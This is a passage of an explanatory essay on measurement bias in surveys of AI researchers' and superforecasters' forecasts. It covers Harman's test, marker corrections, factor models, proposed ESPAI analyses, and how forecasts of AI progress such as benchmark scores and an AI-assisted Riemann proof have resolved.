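Forecasts of narrow tasks would fill the remaining time and replace the omitted questions, so that every session takes eight minutes. In the second session, some of these forecasts should come just before the extinction question. The scenarios would come last, so they can't influence the risk estimates. AI Impacts would keep each person on one timing format and pay most of the $50 after the second session to encourage people to return.

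Asking about prior thought four weeks before asking about risk makes it harder for respondents to infer one answer from the other. Omitting the job questions for half of the FAOL group leaves about 387 people in each half. If answers vary as much as they did in the past, this is enough to detect an effect of about 35 years, half the gap between FAOL and HLMI.

Comparing the two halves of the HLMI group would show how far the average forecast moved in four weeks. To check whether individuals changed their minds in different directions, AI Impacts could ask 200 people from the first half for their HLMI date again in the second session and estimate *s* from their answers.

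Omitting the five-outcome question for half of the respondents tests whether it influences the extinction estimate. To find out how many people this takes, suppose that the question raises the median from 5% to 7%. The calculation rests on four assumptions:

1. The two groups are random, equally large and contain different people.
2. The test should have an 80% chance of detecting the shift and a 5% chance of a false alarm, which gives the usual values of 0.84 and 1.96.
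3. The question multiplies everyone's estimate by 7/5, or 1.4.
4. The logarithms of people's estimates follow a normal curve with a standard deviation (σ) of 1.37.

The last figure comes from the 2023 five-outcome question, where 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least 5% and 38% gave them at least 10%. Suppose that people with an estimate between 3.5% and 7% write 5%. Then 58% have an estimate above 3.5% and 38% have one above 7%. A normal curve through these two points has a σ of 1.37 and a median of 4.6%, close to the published 5%. The number needed in each group is

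n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (π/2) × σ² / (ln 1.4)² ≈ 410

The factor π/2 is there because a median varies more from sample to sample than a mean does. The answer depends heavily on σ, and setting σ to 2 would raise the answer to about 870.

Rounding would hide this shift in the published median. After the shift, about 48% of people would have an estimate above 7% and write at least 10%, but since this is less than half, the median would still be 5%. The analyst should therefore compare the share of people who give at least 10%, which would rise from 38% to 48%. Detecting that difference also takes about 410 people per group.

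The second waves of the two panels suggest that 70% to 77% of respondents would return, so about 1,070 to 1,170 people would have to complete the first session. At ESPAI's response rate of 15%, that would require inviting 7,100 to 7,800 people. If all 2,778 of ESPAI's 2023 respondents completed the first session, about 1,000 people would remain in each half after dropouts, enough to detect a shift from 5% to about 6.2%.

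Detecting a change in a correlation requires far larger samples. To show that a four-week gap weakens the correlation between date and risk from −0.25 to −0.21, AI Impacts would need about 8,800 people in each group. After dropouts, each half of the HLMI group would have 600 to 660, which is enough to detect only a drop to about −0.10. The second session would give ESPAI a correlation less affected by memory and mood, but AI Impacts probably couldn't tell how large those effects had been.

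## Statistical corrections and what they can do with AI survey data

Once a survey is complete, as the 2023 ESPAI is, better design can no longer help it, and an analyst can only look for common method variance in the data and try to remove it. Psychologists have developed several techniques for this, but Podsakoff and colleagues consider none of the popular ones satisfactory.

### Harman's single-factor test

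The easiest technique uses factor analysis, which replaces many correlated answers with a few underlying dimensions, or factors, that would account for the correlations. Harman's test has three steps:

1. Put the answers to all the questions into one factor analysis.
2. Find the share of the total variance that the first factor explains.
3. Conclude that common method bias is a concern if this share is above 50%, and that it is not if the share is lower.

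The reasoning is that a shared method affects every answer, so a strong method influence should appear as one dominant factor.

Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) ran the test in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, using a 2023 survey of 1,099 US adults. The respondents, who were not AI experts, rated how risky AI is, how much they trust it and whether they would support slowing or banning its development. The first factor explained 37% of the variance. Bullock and colleagues called this suggestive but not definitive evidence that the bias was less of a concern.

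Even that gives the test too much credit. If *k* answers all correlate with one another at *r*, the first factor (calculated as a principal component, the simplest method) explains

share = [1 + (k − 1) × r] / k

If the same method influences supplied 26% of the variance in each of seven measures of unrelated things (Cote and Buckley's average), every pair would correlate at 0.26, and the first factor would explain 2.56/7, or 37%, of the total variance. That is below the test's 50% threshold, so the data would pass even though every correlation is spurious. With 20 questions, the method would have to make unrelated answers correlate at 0.47 before the first factor's share reached 50%.

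The test can also give a false positive. If 20 questions all measure one sincere opinion and correlate with each other at 0.60, the first factor explains 62% of the variance even if there is no method bias.

Whether the data pass the test also depends on how the analyst runs it. The correlations Bullock and colleagues published between their six composite scores imply that the first principal component explains about 51% of the variance, just over the threshold. Neither 37% nor 51% is evidence of whether the questionnaire distorted the answers, because people who fear AI have good reason to want it slowed or banned, so their answers would correlate anyway.

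Bozionelos and Simmering (2022), in *Methodological Threat or Myth?*, view the test more favorably. They cite a 2016 simulation by Fuller and colleagues in which it routinely gave false positives, and infer that researchers can probably trust the thousands of studies in which it detected no bias. But in that simulation, a shared method inflated correlations only when it supplied more than about 60% of the variance, because random error lowered them at the same time. A test with a 50% threshold will seldom miss an effect that large, but it will miss the spurious correlations of 0.1 to 0.26 that are plausible in AI surveys. Random error does not offset those when the true correlation is zero.

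If the test measured method variance, it would give lower figures when researchers collect answers at different times or from different people. Howard and colleagues (2024) compared published results and found that the test did not reliably distinguish between research designs. Podsakoff and colleagues recommend that researchers stop using it.

The digital minds survey allows a more informative check for acquiescence. People rated their agreement with both "I support" and "I oppose" government regulation that slows AI development, on a scale from 1 to 7. Sincere answers to exact opposites should add up to 8 on average, and these added up to 8.30, so there was a little acquiescence. Perceived risk correlated at 0.64 with support for bans, measured with three statements in favour, and at 0.60 with support for a slowdown, measured with three statements, one of them reversed. Acquiescence would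 raise the first correlation much more than the second. The comparison is loose because the two policies differ, but it suggests that acquiescence contributed little to these correlations.

### Subtracting a marker's correlation

In 2001, Michael Lindell and David Whitney proposed a correction that uses a marker variable, a question that is not expected to have any real link to the others. If answers to the marker still correlate with answers to the other questions, the shared method is presumably the cause.

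Suppose the method supplies the same share *m* of the variance in every answer, and the trait supplies the rest. (In the earlier formula, *m* stood for the correlation between two method influences. Here it is the marker's correlation.) Answers about unrelated subjects then correlate at *m*, while answers about two traits with a true correlation of ρ correlate at

r = (1 − m) × ρ + m

Solving for ρ gives Lindell and Whitney's formula:

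adjusted r = (r − m) / (1 − m)

If two answers correlate at 0.40 and the marker correlates with them at 0.10, the adjusted correlation is (0.40 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10), or 0.33. The adjustment reduces a correlation to zero only when the marker's correlation is equally large, which here means 0.40.

The formula assumes that the method affects all answers equally and in the same direction, and that there is no random error. The last assumption causes the most error. The table shows the correction applied to the correlations implied by Cote and Buckley's variance shares, using a perfect marker with a correlation of exactly 0.26.

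| True correlation | Observed | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

The correction removes the correlation that the survey method added but leaves the shrinkage caused by random error. When the true correlation is above about 0.26, the corrected figure is further from the true value than the uncorrected one.

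Negative correlations need extra care. At the 2026 meeting on existential risk, AGI dates and risk estimates correlated at −0.25. If a marker correlated at 0.10 with both, the formula would give an adjusted correlation of −0.39. If it correlated at −0.10 with the dates and 0.10 with the risk estimates, the analyst would reverse the dates before applying the formula, which would give −0.17 in the original direction. The correction can strengthen or weaken the estimated link between early dates and high risk, depending on which way the shared habit pushes the dates.

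Published marker tests rarely find a problem. Bozionelos and Simmering describe a review of 36 doctoral dissertations that used a marker, 35 of which concluded that their results were unbiased. In a review of 174 single-source studies of planned behaviour, about 95% of correlations remained statistically significant after correction. But significance is a poor measure of bias, because in a large survey a correlation that falls from 0.40 to 0.33 remains significant despite losing about a sixth of its size.

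A good marker resembles the other questions in format, has no theoretical link to them, and is chosen before anyone sees the data. One of the researchers who reviewed published uses of markers told Social Science Space that many "had not been chosen or implemented properly".

Podsakoff and colleagues point out that even a good marker probably cannot detect the consistency motif or implicit theories, because both depend on respondents seeing a connection between two questions, and respondents see none between the marker and the other questions. This is a serious gap for AI surveys, because an expert who bases their risk estimate on their predicted date, by the rule "the sooner, the worse", would still answer an unrelated question normally.

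### Adding a method factor

Confirmatory factor analysis works on individual questions. The analyst states in advance which questions measure which trait, and software estimates how strongly each answer depends on it. A method factor can be added:

answer = a × trait + b × method + random error

The software estimates *a* and *b* separately for each question, so the method can affect some answers more than others. Random error has its own term.

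The unmeasured latent factor technique adds a method factor that represents whatever all the answers have in common, without using any question to measure it directly. If the model fits the data better with this factor, the analyst concludes that there is method variance and checks whether the correlation between the traits remains after accounting for it. But in a survey about AI, the factor may be a real opinion that affects every answer, such as worry about AI, and removing it would remove what the survey was meant to measure.

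The marker model avoids some of this confusion by using marker questions to define the method factor. The analyst compares a model in which this factor affects only the marker questions with models in which it also affects the other questions, first equally and then unequally. A final comparison shows whether the method changes the correlation between the traits.

Hettie Richardson, Marcia Simmering and Michael Sturman tested these techniques in 2009 on artificial data, for which they knew the true correlations and the amount of method variance. The table shows how often each technique was right about whether method variance was present, as Bozionelos and Simmering report the results. (Simmering is an author of both papers.)

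| Technique | Correct overall | Correct with an ideal marker |
|---|---|---|
| Unmeasured latent factor | 41% | Uses no marker |
| Lindell and Whitney's marker correction | 69% | 72% |
| Marker model in factor analysis | 73% | 84% |

The unmeasured factor was right less than half the time, worse than a coin toss. The techniques also had a nearly 50% chance of indicating bias in data that contained no method variance, although the marker model rarely gave a false positive for method variance when it had an ideal marker.

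The three techniques that Richardson and colleagues tested were worse at correcting bias than at detecting it. None produced estimated correlations closer to the true values than the uncorrected estimates, and the errors were largest when the true correlation was not zero. Richardson and colleagues therefore advised against using any of the three to correct results.

Later simulations also found problems with the unmeasured factor. Chin and colleagues (2012) tested a variant that produced negligible estimates of method bias whether the data contained none, some or a lot. Spector and colleagues (2019) showed that when several method influences are present, modelling them as one factor can produce larger errors than ignoring them.

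The multitrait-multimethod matrix doesn't require a marker variable, because each person answers about every trait by every method. The usual statistical model requires at least three traits and three methods. The results are hard to interpret because analysts tend to attribute to the method whatever the traits don't explain. Between 1987 and 1990, three analyses of the same set of published studies reached different conclusions. Williams, Cote and Buckley concluded that method variance was a danger, Spector concluded that it might be a myth, and Bagozzi and Yi took a position in between.

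Podsakoff and colleagues see most promise in measuring a suspected cause of bias directly. A survey could include questions about mood, for example, and the analyst could check whether two answers still correlate among people in the same mood. This corrects only for causes that someone thought to measure, but readers know which causes those are.

### What ESPAI's public data allow

Grace and colleagues posted the anonymized answers and the full questionnaire on the Open Science Framework, a public repository. Adamczewski reanalysed the timing answers and published the code and data. That reanalysis compares ways of fitting and averaging the forecasts but does not test for common method variance, and nobody seems to have published such a test on ESPAI. Anyone who wants to run one faces three obstacles.

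First, most of the important opinions have only one question each. For the HLMI date and the probability of an extremely bad outcome, the data supply one correlation, but the earlier formula for splitting a correlation has six unknowns, so a latent factor model can't be solved. The three pairs of a year and a probability in each forecast are points on one curve in one format, so they aren't three independent measures of an opinion. Some opinions do have sets of similar questions, such as those on the eleven worrying scenarios, but a dominant factor in the answers could again be real concern about AI rather than bias.

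Random assignment also leaves many pairs of questions with few people who answered both. About 250 people forecast each narrow task, and each of them forecast three of the other 38. If the software drew the tasks independently, only about 20 people (250 × 3/38) answered any given pair. With 20 people, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of zero runs from −0.44 to 0.44. Harman's test uses the correlations between all the questions, and an analyst who calculates each one from a different small group may get a set of correlations that no single group could produce. The multitrait-multimethod matrix can't be used at all. Nobody gave dates in both formats, and nobody forecast both HLMI and FAOL, so the correlations it depends on can't be calculated.

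The third obstacle is the answer "never", which Grace and colleagues recorded as 100 million years. They report that the exact number made no difference to their analysis, but such a large value can badly distort an ordinary correlation. In the fixed-probabilities format, the median wait for a 50% chance of FAOL was 70 years, while the mean was about 784,000. With about 387 people in that format, each "never" adds about 258,000 years to the mean, so about three people must have given that answer. If the same three also answered "never" for surgeons, the two sets of dates would correlate at almost exactly 1, whatever everyone else answered. This error would affect every technique that starts from ordinary correlations.

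A rank correlation solves most of the problem of "never" answers, because it uses only the order of the answers and "never" ranks last. It works less well in the fixed-years format. More than half of the respondents gave full automation of labor (FAOL) a 0% chance within ten years, so people who mean "never" are tied with people who mean "not that soon". An analyst should use the answers for the longest period instead.

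The randomization that leaves so many gaps also allows a better test than a marker. If respondents are randomly assigned different formats or wordings, and a correlation differs between the groups by more than chance would explain, the method must have caused the difference. The analyst doesn't have to assume that a marker is unrelated to the subject or that a hidden factor represents the method.

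The three analyses below use this property where they can. Their predictions follow from each hypothesis and are not results.

### Dates within and across formats

The variables are each person's HLMI forecast, forecasts for four narrow tasks, and probability of an extremely bad outcome. For HLMI, the analyst would use the number of years until a 50% chance in one question format and the probability within 20 years in the other, reversing the probability so that a higher value always means a later date. For the tasks, the analyst would rank the forecasts within each task and format, then average each person's four ranks. This avoids relying on the small number of people who answered any particular pair of questions.

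The statistic is the rank correlation between HLMI and task answers, calculated separately for the 837 people in the fixed-years format and the 875 in the fixed-probabilities format. The analyst would then convert all answers to dates, rank the two groups together and recalculate the correlation. Only this last step requires fitted curves. Adamczewski found that the original method fits more than 15% of individual forecasts extremely poorly. This hardly affects the averaged forecast, but a correlation depends on each person's own date, so Adamczewski's more flexible curves are safer.

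| Influence at work | HLMI and task dates, within each format | HLMI and task dates, formats pooled | HLMI date and risk, fixed years | HLMI date and risk, fixed probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the gap between formats | Zero | About 0.1 | Zero | Zero |
| General expectation of fast or slow progress | Positive | Positive | Zero | Zero |
| Habit of writing large numbers | Positive | Positive | Negative | Positive |
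| Belief that sooner is worse | No prediction | No prediction | Negative | Negative |

The last two columns are the most useful. A habit of writing large numbers raises the risk estimate in both formats, but it makes the date earlier when the years are fixed and later when the probabilities are fixed. The habit therefore lowers the correlation between date and risk in the first format and raises it in the second, while a real belief shifts it in the same direction in both. If the belief contributes *b* and the habit contributes *h*, the correlation is *b* − *h* with fixed years and *b* + *h* with fixed probabilities. If the analyst found correlations of −0.25 and −0.05, their average, −0.15, would estimate the belief's contribution, and half the difference, 0.10, would estimate the habit's. With groups of this size, the 95% confidence interval for each would be about ±0.05.

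This assumes that the habit is equally strong for years and percentages, which may not be true. The analysis also can't separate belief from mood, because gloomy people would give earlier dates and higher risks in both formats.

### Two answers about extinction, by wording

The analysis would compare each respondent's probability of an extremely bad outcome with their later answer about extinction or similar disempowerment. Respondents randomly received one of three wordings of the later question. For each wording, the analyst would calculate the rank correlation between the two answers, and also the share of respondents who gave exactly the same number for both.

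If people mostly copied their earlier answer, exact repeats should be about equally common in all three groups. If they read each question afresh, repeats should be most common for the broadest wording and less common for the version limited to the next 100 years, where a larger share of the people who changed their number should also have lowered it. The rank correlations should follow the same pattern as the repeats. With about 40% repeating, a seven-percentage-point difference between the broadest and 100-year versions could be detected reliably.

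Some answers will match by chance because people favour round numbers. If 20% of people answered 5% on each of two questions and the answers were unrelated, 4% of people would answer 5% on both. To estimate how many matches are due to chance, the analyst can pair each person's first answer with the second answer of someone else in the same group, and repeat this many times with new pairings.

Unequal shares of repeated answers would be more informative than equal shares, because they would show that at least some people responded to the wording. Equal shares would not prove copying, since someone who thinks that AI will either cause extinction this century or not at all has good reason to give the same number with or without a time limit in the question.

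### A marker about past progress

Grace and colleagues also asked about the causes of past progress in AI. Respondents estimated, as a percentage, how much less progress the field would have made over the previous decade with half the funding. They answered similar questions about researcher effort, training data, computing costs and algorithms. The funding question is a reasonable marker because its answer is a percentage, like the answers to the risk questions, and views on what money achieved in the 2010s have no obvious connection with views on extinction.

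The other variables are the probability of an extremely bad outcome and, in the fixed-years format, the probability of HLMI within 20 years. The analyst would calculate the marker's rank correlation with each. Both correlations should be positive and similar in size if some people habitually write large percentages, and near zero if no one does. If only one is clearly positive, the marker is probably related to that question's subject and the analyst should not use it for a correction.

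The estimate of the marker correlation would be imprecise. If about 650 people answered the marker question, as with several other questions in the survey, only about 200 of them would also have forecast HLMI in the fixed-years format. A marker correlation of 0.10 would then have a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.24. Lindell and Whitney's formula would adjust an observed correlation of 0.40 to 0.42 at the lower limit and 0.21 at the upper limit.

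Grace and colleagues received more answers of 0% and 100% to this question than they expected, and they suspect that some people misunderstood it. A marker correlation near zero could therefore mean that there is no habit or that the marker measures it badly. In either case, the result would not measure implicit theories or copying. The analyst should choose the marker and publish the plan before opening the data, because it would be easy to pick, from five similar questions, the one that gives the preferred answer.

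### Why a corrected correlation cannot repair a median

Suppose mentioning human extinction doubles everyone's estimate of the probability of an extremely bad outcome. The median rises from 2.5% to 5%, but every correlation with the estimate stays the same, just as it did when the invented researchers' dates all moved back by 15 years. Harman's test, the marker correction and the latent factor models all start from correlations or similar measures, so they would give the same results for the doubled answers as for the originals and could not detect the change in the median.

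Analysts can include averages in a factor model, but they then have to choose the average of the method factor themselves. They usually set it to zero, which assumes that the method doesn't bias the answers overall, when they need to find out whether it does.

The marker can't show how respondents would answer if they had no habit of writing large percentages, because nobody knows which marker score indicates no habit. An analyst could estimate how the probability of disaster rises with the marker, but would need that score to read off the unbiased answer. Someone who says that half the funding would have meant 40% less progress might be exaggerating, understating or exactly right. Since the correct figure is unknown, the analyst can't tell which respondents' estimates of extinction to treat as unbiased.

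## Second sources such as other forecasters, behaviour and outcomes

Organizational psychologists avoid much of this bias by getting one of the two ratings from a different person. If employees rate how supportive their supervisor is and the supervisor rates how helpful each employee is, an employee's bad mood can affect only the first rating. Using separate raters usually weakens the correlation. But in the meta-analyses that Podsakoff and colleagues collected, at least a fifth of the correlations between a favourable predictor and an unfavourable outcome were stronger when the two ratings came from different people.

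Adding a second source works in employee surveys because a supervisor can observe an employee's work, but no one can directly observe a researcher's belief that AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. A colleague could guess the figure, but mostly from what the researcher has said, so the information would still come from the researcher. Analysts therefore have to use other people's forecasts, the researcher's behaviour and eventual outcomes as substitutes.

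Comparing groups comes closest to the original remedy. An analyst could randomly split each country's ESPAI respondents in two, then take the average HLMI date from one half and the average risk estimate from the other. No individual's mood or memory could then create a correlation between the two averages, but a national habit of giving high numbers still could. The correlation would also describe countries rather than individual researchers, and with only about 20 countries it would be very imprecise.

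### Different people, same form

In the XPT, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%, about eight times as much.

Surveying a second group changes the source but not the method, because both groups read the same wording and fill in the same boxes. If the format made everyone's answer ten times too high, the right medians would be 0.038% and 0.3%, and the ratio between them would still be about eight. The ratio is therefore better evidence than either median. The format could still distort the ratio, since superforecasters have more practice with small probabilities and may be less sensitive to the format.

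Agreement between groups can be just as misleading. The public's median estimate of the chance of extinction matched the ESPAI researchers' 5% in one question format, but was a tiny fraction of that in another that gave examples of rare events.

The XPT figures don't directly test ESPAI's 5% either. They cover only extinction this century, while ESPAI's broadest extinction question also includes permanent disempowerment and has no deadline. AI experts with the same views as ESPAI's respondents should therefore give a lower number in the XPT.

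LEAP compares three groups on many more questions. The first two rows of the table come from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The last two come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers a survey in April and May 2026.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless share of US ride-hailing trips in 2030 (median) | 20% | 8% | 12% |
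| Share of LEAP's panel that will choose "rapid progress" in 2030 (mean) | 23% | 14% | 26% |
| Year AI completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success (median) | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years (share who agree) | 58% | 70% | 42% |

No group consistently expects the fastest AI progress. The public expects the most support for "rapid progress" but the slowest advance on software tasks, and superforecasters are more cautious than experts about driverless cars but not about software. Differences between the groups in general enthusiasm for AI would not produce this pattern. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* also found no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry, which is some evidence that a stake in the industry doesn't drive the experts' forecasts.

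The groups' opinions can converge over time. LEAP asked both groups twice, nine months apart, to rate AI's expected impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap. Both groups had seen nine months of progress in AI, but LEAP had also published the first results in between, so some superforecasters may have raised their ratings because they knew what the experts thought.

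### Two dates of 2047

In the same 2026 survey, the median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

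The second date matches ESPAI's 2047 for HLMI but doesn't confirm that estimate, because LEAP defines AGI differently. LEAP's definition excludes physical work and allows a higher cost, which makes AGI easier to reach than HLMI, though it also sets a higher standard of performance. LEAP's respondents were also forecasting a vote, since AGI counts as having arrived when more than half of LEAP's panelists agree that it exists.

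LEAP's dates are also conditional. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100, and 2050 is the median date if it does. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. It reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. The conditional forecast rises from 50% by 2050 to 75% by 2065, so linear interpolation puts that point at about 2057. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from different questions, but a headline of "AGI by 2050" makes the experts sound more confident than they were.

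### Careers, bets and signatures

Behaviour can reveal whether people take their own estimates seriously. A researcher who gives up a well-paid job to work on AI safety has done more than write 20% in a box. The difficulty is working back from the choice to the probability. Suppose a person takes the safety job if

p × d × v > c

where *p* is the probability of catastrophe, *d* the share of that risk the person expects to remove, *v* the value they place on preventing catastrophe, and *c* what the move costs them in pay and enjoyment. Someone who puts the risk at 1% may move because they care a great deal about future generations. Someone who puts it at 30% may stay because they think nothing can be done. Others join a leading AI company precisely because they think AI is dangerous and want careful people there, so colleagues in the same job may hold opposite beliefs.

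Respondents' careers are more useful for testing associations. Grace and colleagues have linked ESPAI answers to public citation counts. They could also check whether people who gave high risk estimates in 2023 published more on AI safety in the next three years. A passing mood during the survey could not produce that correlation, but a lasting wish to appear responsible might.

A bet can measure how strongly someone holds a belief, but nobody can collect on a bet that the world will end, so the sceptic usually pays first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid the AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky breaks even if the probability of the world ending is 50%. But the bet is also a 13-year loan. For someone who would otherwise borrow at 2% above inflation,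 the break-even probability is 35%. At 5.5% it is zero, so someone who saw no chance of AI ending the world by 2030 could accept the same terms.

Bets on the date of AGI avoid this problem because both sides expect to be alive to collect. These bets need a clear definition of AGI and a judge. They also attract unusually confident people, so the odds may be weak evidence of what researchers in general believe.

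Signing a statement risks less than betting, and signatures are harder to interpret. In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. People who put the risk at 1% and at 50% could both sincerely sign it. A public statement also records only agreement. Those who did not sign may have objected or may never have been invited, and those who did may have wanted to look responsible or to join respected colleagues.

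Sarma and colleagues give weight to investment because investors are informed and have "skin in the game". Investment is reasonable evidence about the commercial prospects of AI, but poor evidence about HLMI or extinction. An investor can profit from software that writes code even if machines never do every task. Fear of extinction is also no reason to sell shares, because the money would be worthless if extinction happened.

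### What has resolved so far

Of these substitutes, only outcomes directly test the level of an estimate. Sarma and colleagues complain that the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to check calibration, or whether events rated 20% likely happen about 20% of the time.

ESPAI has contributed little to this record because it asks when things will be feasible without setting rules for judging whether they are. Its 2023 forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance of being feasible by 2027, but if it isn't feasible by then, the result will be consistent with both that forecast and almost any more sceptical one. The 39 narrow tasks are more promising. An analyst could add up the forecast probabilities that each would be feasible by the end of 2026, then ask independent judges to count how many are. If the probabilities added up to 12 and the judges counted 20, the researchers would have underestimated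 the pace of progress.

The XPT has the best record for checking forecasts against outcomes. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions have known outcomes. The table shows the probabilities each group gave in 2022 to AI progress that later occurred.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
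| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI all four times. The outcomes were not independent, because the same general advances in language models improved every score, so the chance of all four lies between two extremes. If they were independent, it would be the product of the four probabilities, about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 by the experts'. If one breakthrough decided all four, it would equal the probability of the least likely outcome, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. This is strong evidence that the superforecasters' forecasts of AI progress were too low, and moderate evidence that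 the experts' were.

The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Both groups overestimated green technology. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air that year, the experts expected 0.60 million tonnes and the superforecasters 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, so the experts' better AI forecasts don't show that they understand technology better in general.

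The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the participants with two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Individual forecasters failed to beat either. The median of their forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, which made it slightly better than the no-change rule but not clearly better than trend extrapolation. This is a good reason to quote medians instead of individual experts, but a median only cancels errors that differ between people. All four AI medians were too low, so the forecasters must have shared some of their error.

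LEAP is much newer, and most of its questions are still open. For one, respondents forecast the longest software task, measured by the time it takes a human expert, that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. When the survey opened on April 20, the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, before the survey closed, the evaluation organization METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That exceeded the public's median and was 18 minutes short of the experts', with more than seven months left in the year.

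An earlier forecast looked accurate for longer. In 2025 the median expert expected the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, to reach 31% by the end of the year. The best score was 29% in November, with several weeks left for a new model to raise it.

### The Riemann hypothesis

LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports an August and September 2025 survey of 277 experts that included a question on the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

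About fourteen months later, on November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that two organizations behind the proof-checking language Lean endorsed it the next day. Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

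The proof is complete, but LEAP's question requires the Clay Institute to credibly report that AI has found a solution, or that people who testify to substantial help from AI have found one. In the second case, most of a panel of five mathematicians must also agree that the AI's contribution was original and important, and that the solution would probably have been impossible without it. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated December 4, calls the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance". It adds that the path to rigorous human understanding will be arduous, and defends the unhurried evaluation that the prize rules require.

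The question has not formally resolved, but it will very probably resolve as "yes" by 2030. The 2027 deadline is less certain. Many forecasters who gave low probabilities pointed out that the institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize. However, LEAP requires only a report of a solution, not an award, so "yes" by 2027 is also possible.

Slightly different rules would give a different result. In Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), 17 forecasters gave a median of December 2035 for an AI system "operating independently" to solve one and have the result published in a peer-reviewed journal. Alpöge's guidance probably disqualifies the Riemann proof under that condition, so the same proof can make LEAP's experts look too cautious without counting against the Metaculus forecast.

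LEAP's experts may be well calibrated even though they gave the proof a 20% chance and it happened, since events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five. Suppose we start out thinking it equally likely that the experts are well calibrated and that they are too cautious, with events they rate at 20% happening half the time. The proof is 2.5 times as likely if they are too cautious, which raises our confidence in that explanation from 50% to 71%. Even 71% is too high, because the proof is the reason people are looking at this question rather than one of LEAP's many others.

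A run of such events would be much more convincing. If ten unrelated events each had a 20% chance, two would happen on average, and six or more would happen only about 0.6% of the time. A fair count requires choosing the questions before knowing the answers and giving related questions less weight than unrelated ones. The olympiad medal and the Riemann proof, for example, both reflect rapid progress in AI mathematics. Together with the other benchmarks, they are good evidence that forecasters have underestimated AI's progress on problems with checkable answers. They are weaker evidence about the date of HLMI, which also requires machines to do the work of surgeons and plumbers.

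One XPT question, on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, will be a sharper test. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts by a factor of 9, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.09 (0.99/0.91).

### Why extinction forecasts stay untested

This imbalance is complete for extinction, because nobody would be left to score the forecasts if humanity died out. The median superforecaster gave humanity a 99.62% chance of surviving until 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 97%. Survival would therefore favour the superforecasters by a factor of 1.03, which is almost no evidence after a wait of more than seventy years. Researchers also cannot test the forecasts on repeated cases, because there is only one humanity.

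The next best option would be to find out whose short-term forecasts are accurate and trust those people on extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this with the XPT, but the correlations between short-term accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute says it looks forward to making the same comparison with LEAP to see what the most accurate forecasters believe about other topics.

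Comparing XPT forecasters' accuracy with their extinction estimates does not fully remove single-source bias. The outcomes are independent of the forecasters, but both the accuracy score and the extinction estimate depend on numbers the same person wrote. Many XPT questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, so a habit of writing small probabilities would improve someone's score and also lower their estimate of extinction. Low estimates would then appear to go with good judgment. The correlations were near zero, which suggests that this habit was weak or that something else offset it.

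These results also do not show that accuracy is irrelevant to judging extinction risk. Thirty-eight questions give a rough measure of skill, and random error in that measure pushes correlations towards zero. The most and least accurate groups of XPT participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, so any correlation with skill would be hard to detect.

LEAP found something similar among members of the public whose accuracy other studies had measured. Their accuracy was only weakly related to their forecasts about AI, with correlations between −0.2 and 0.27. On the Millennium Prize question, less accurate forecasters tended to expect faster progress, so a reader who relied on the forecasters with the best records would have been more surprised by the Riemann proof.

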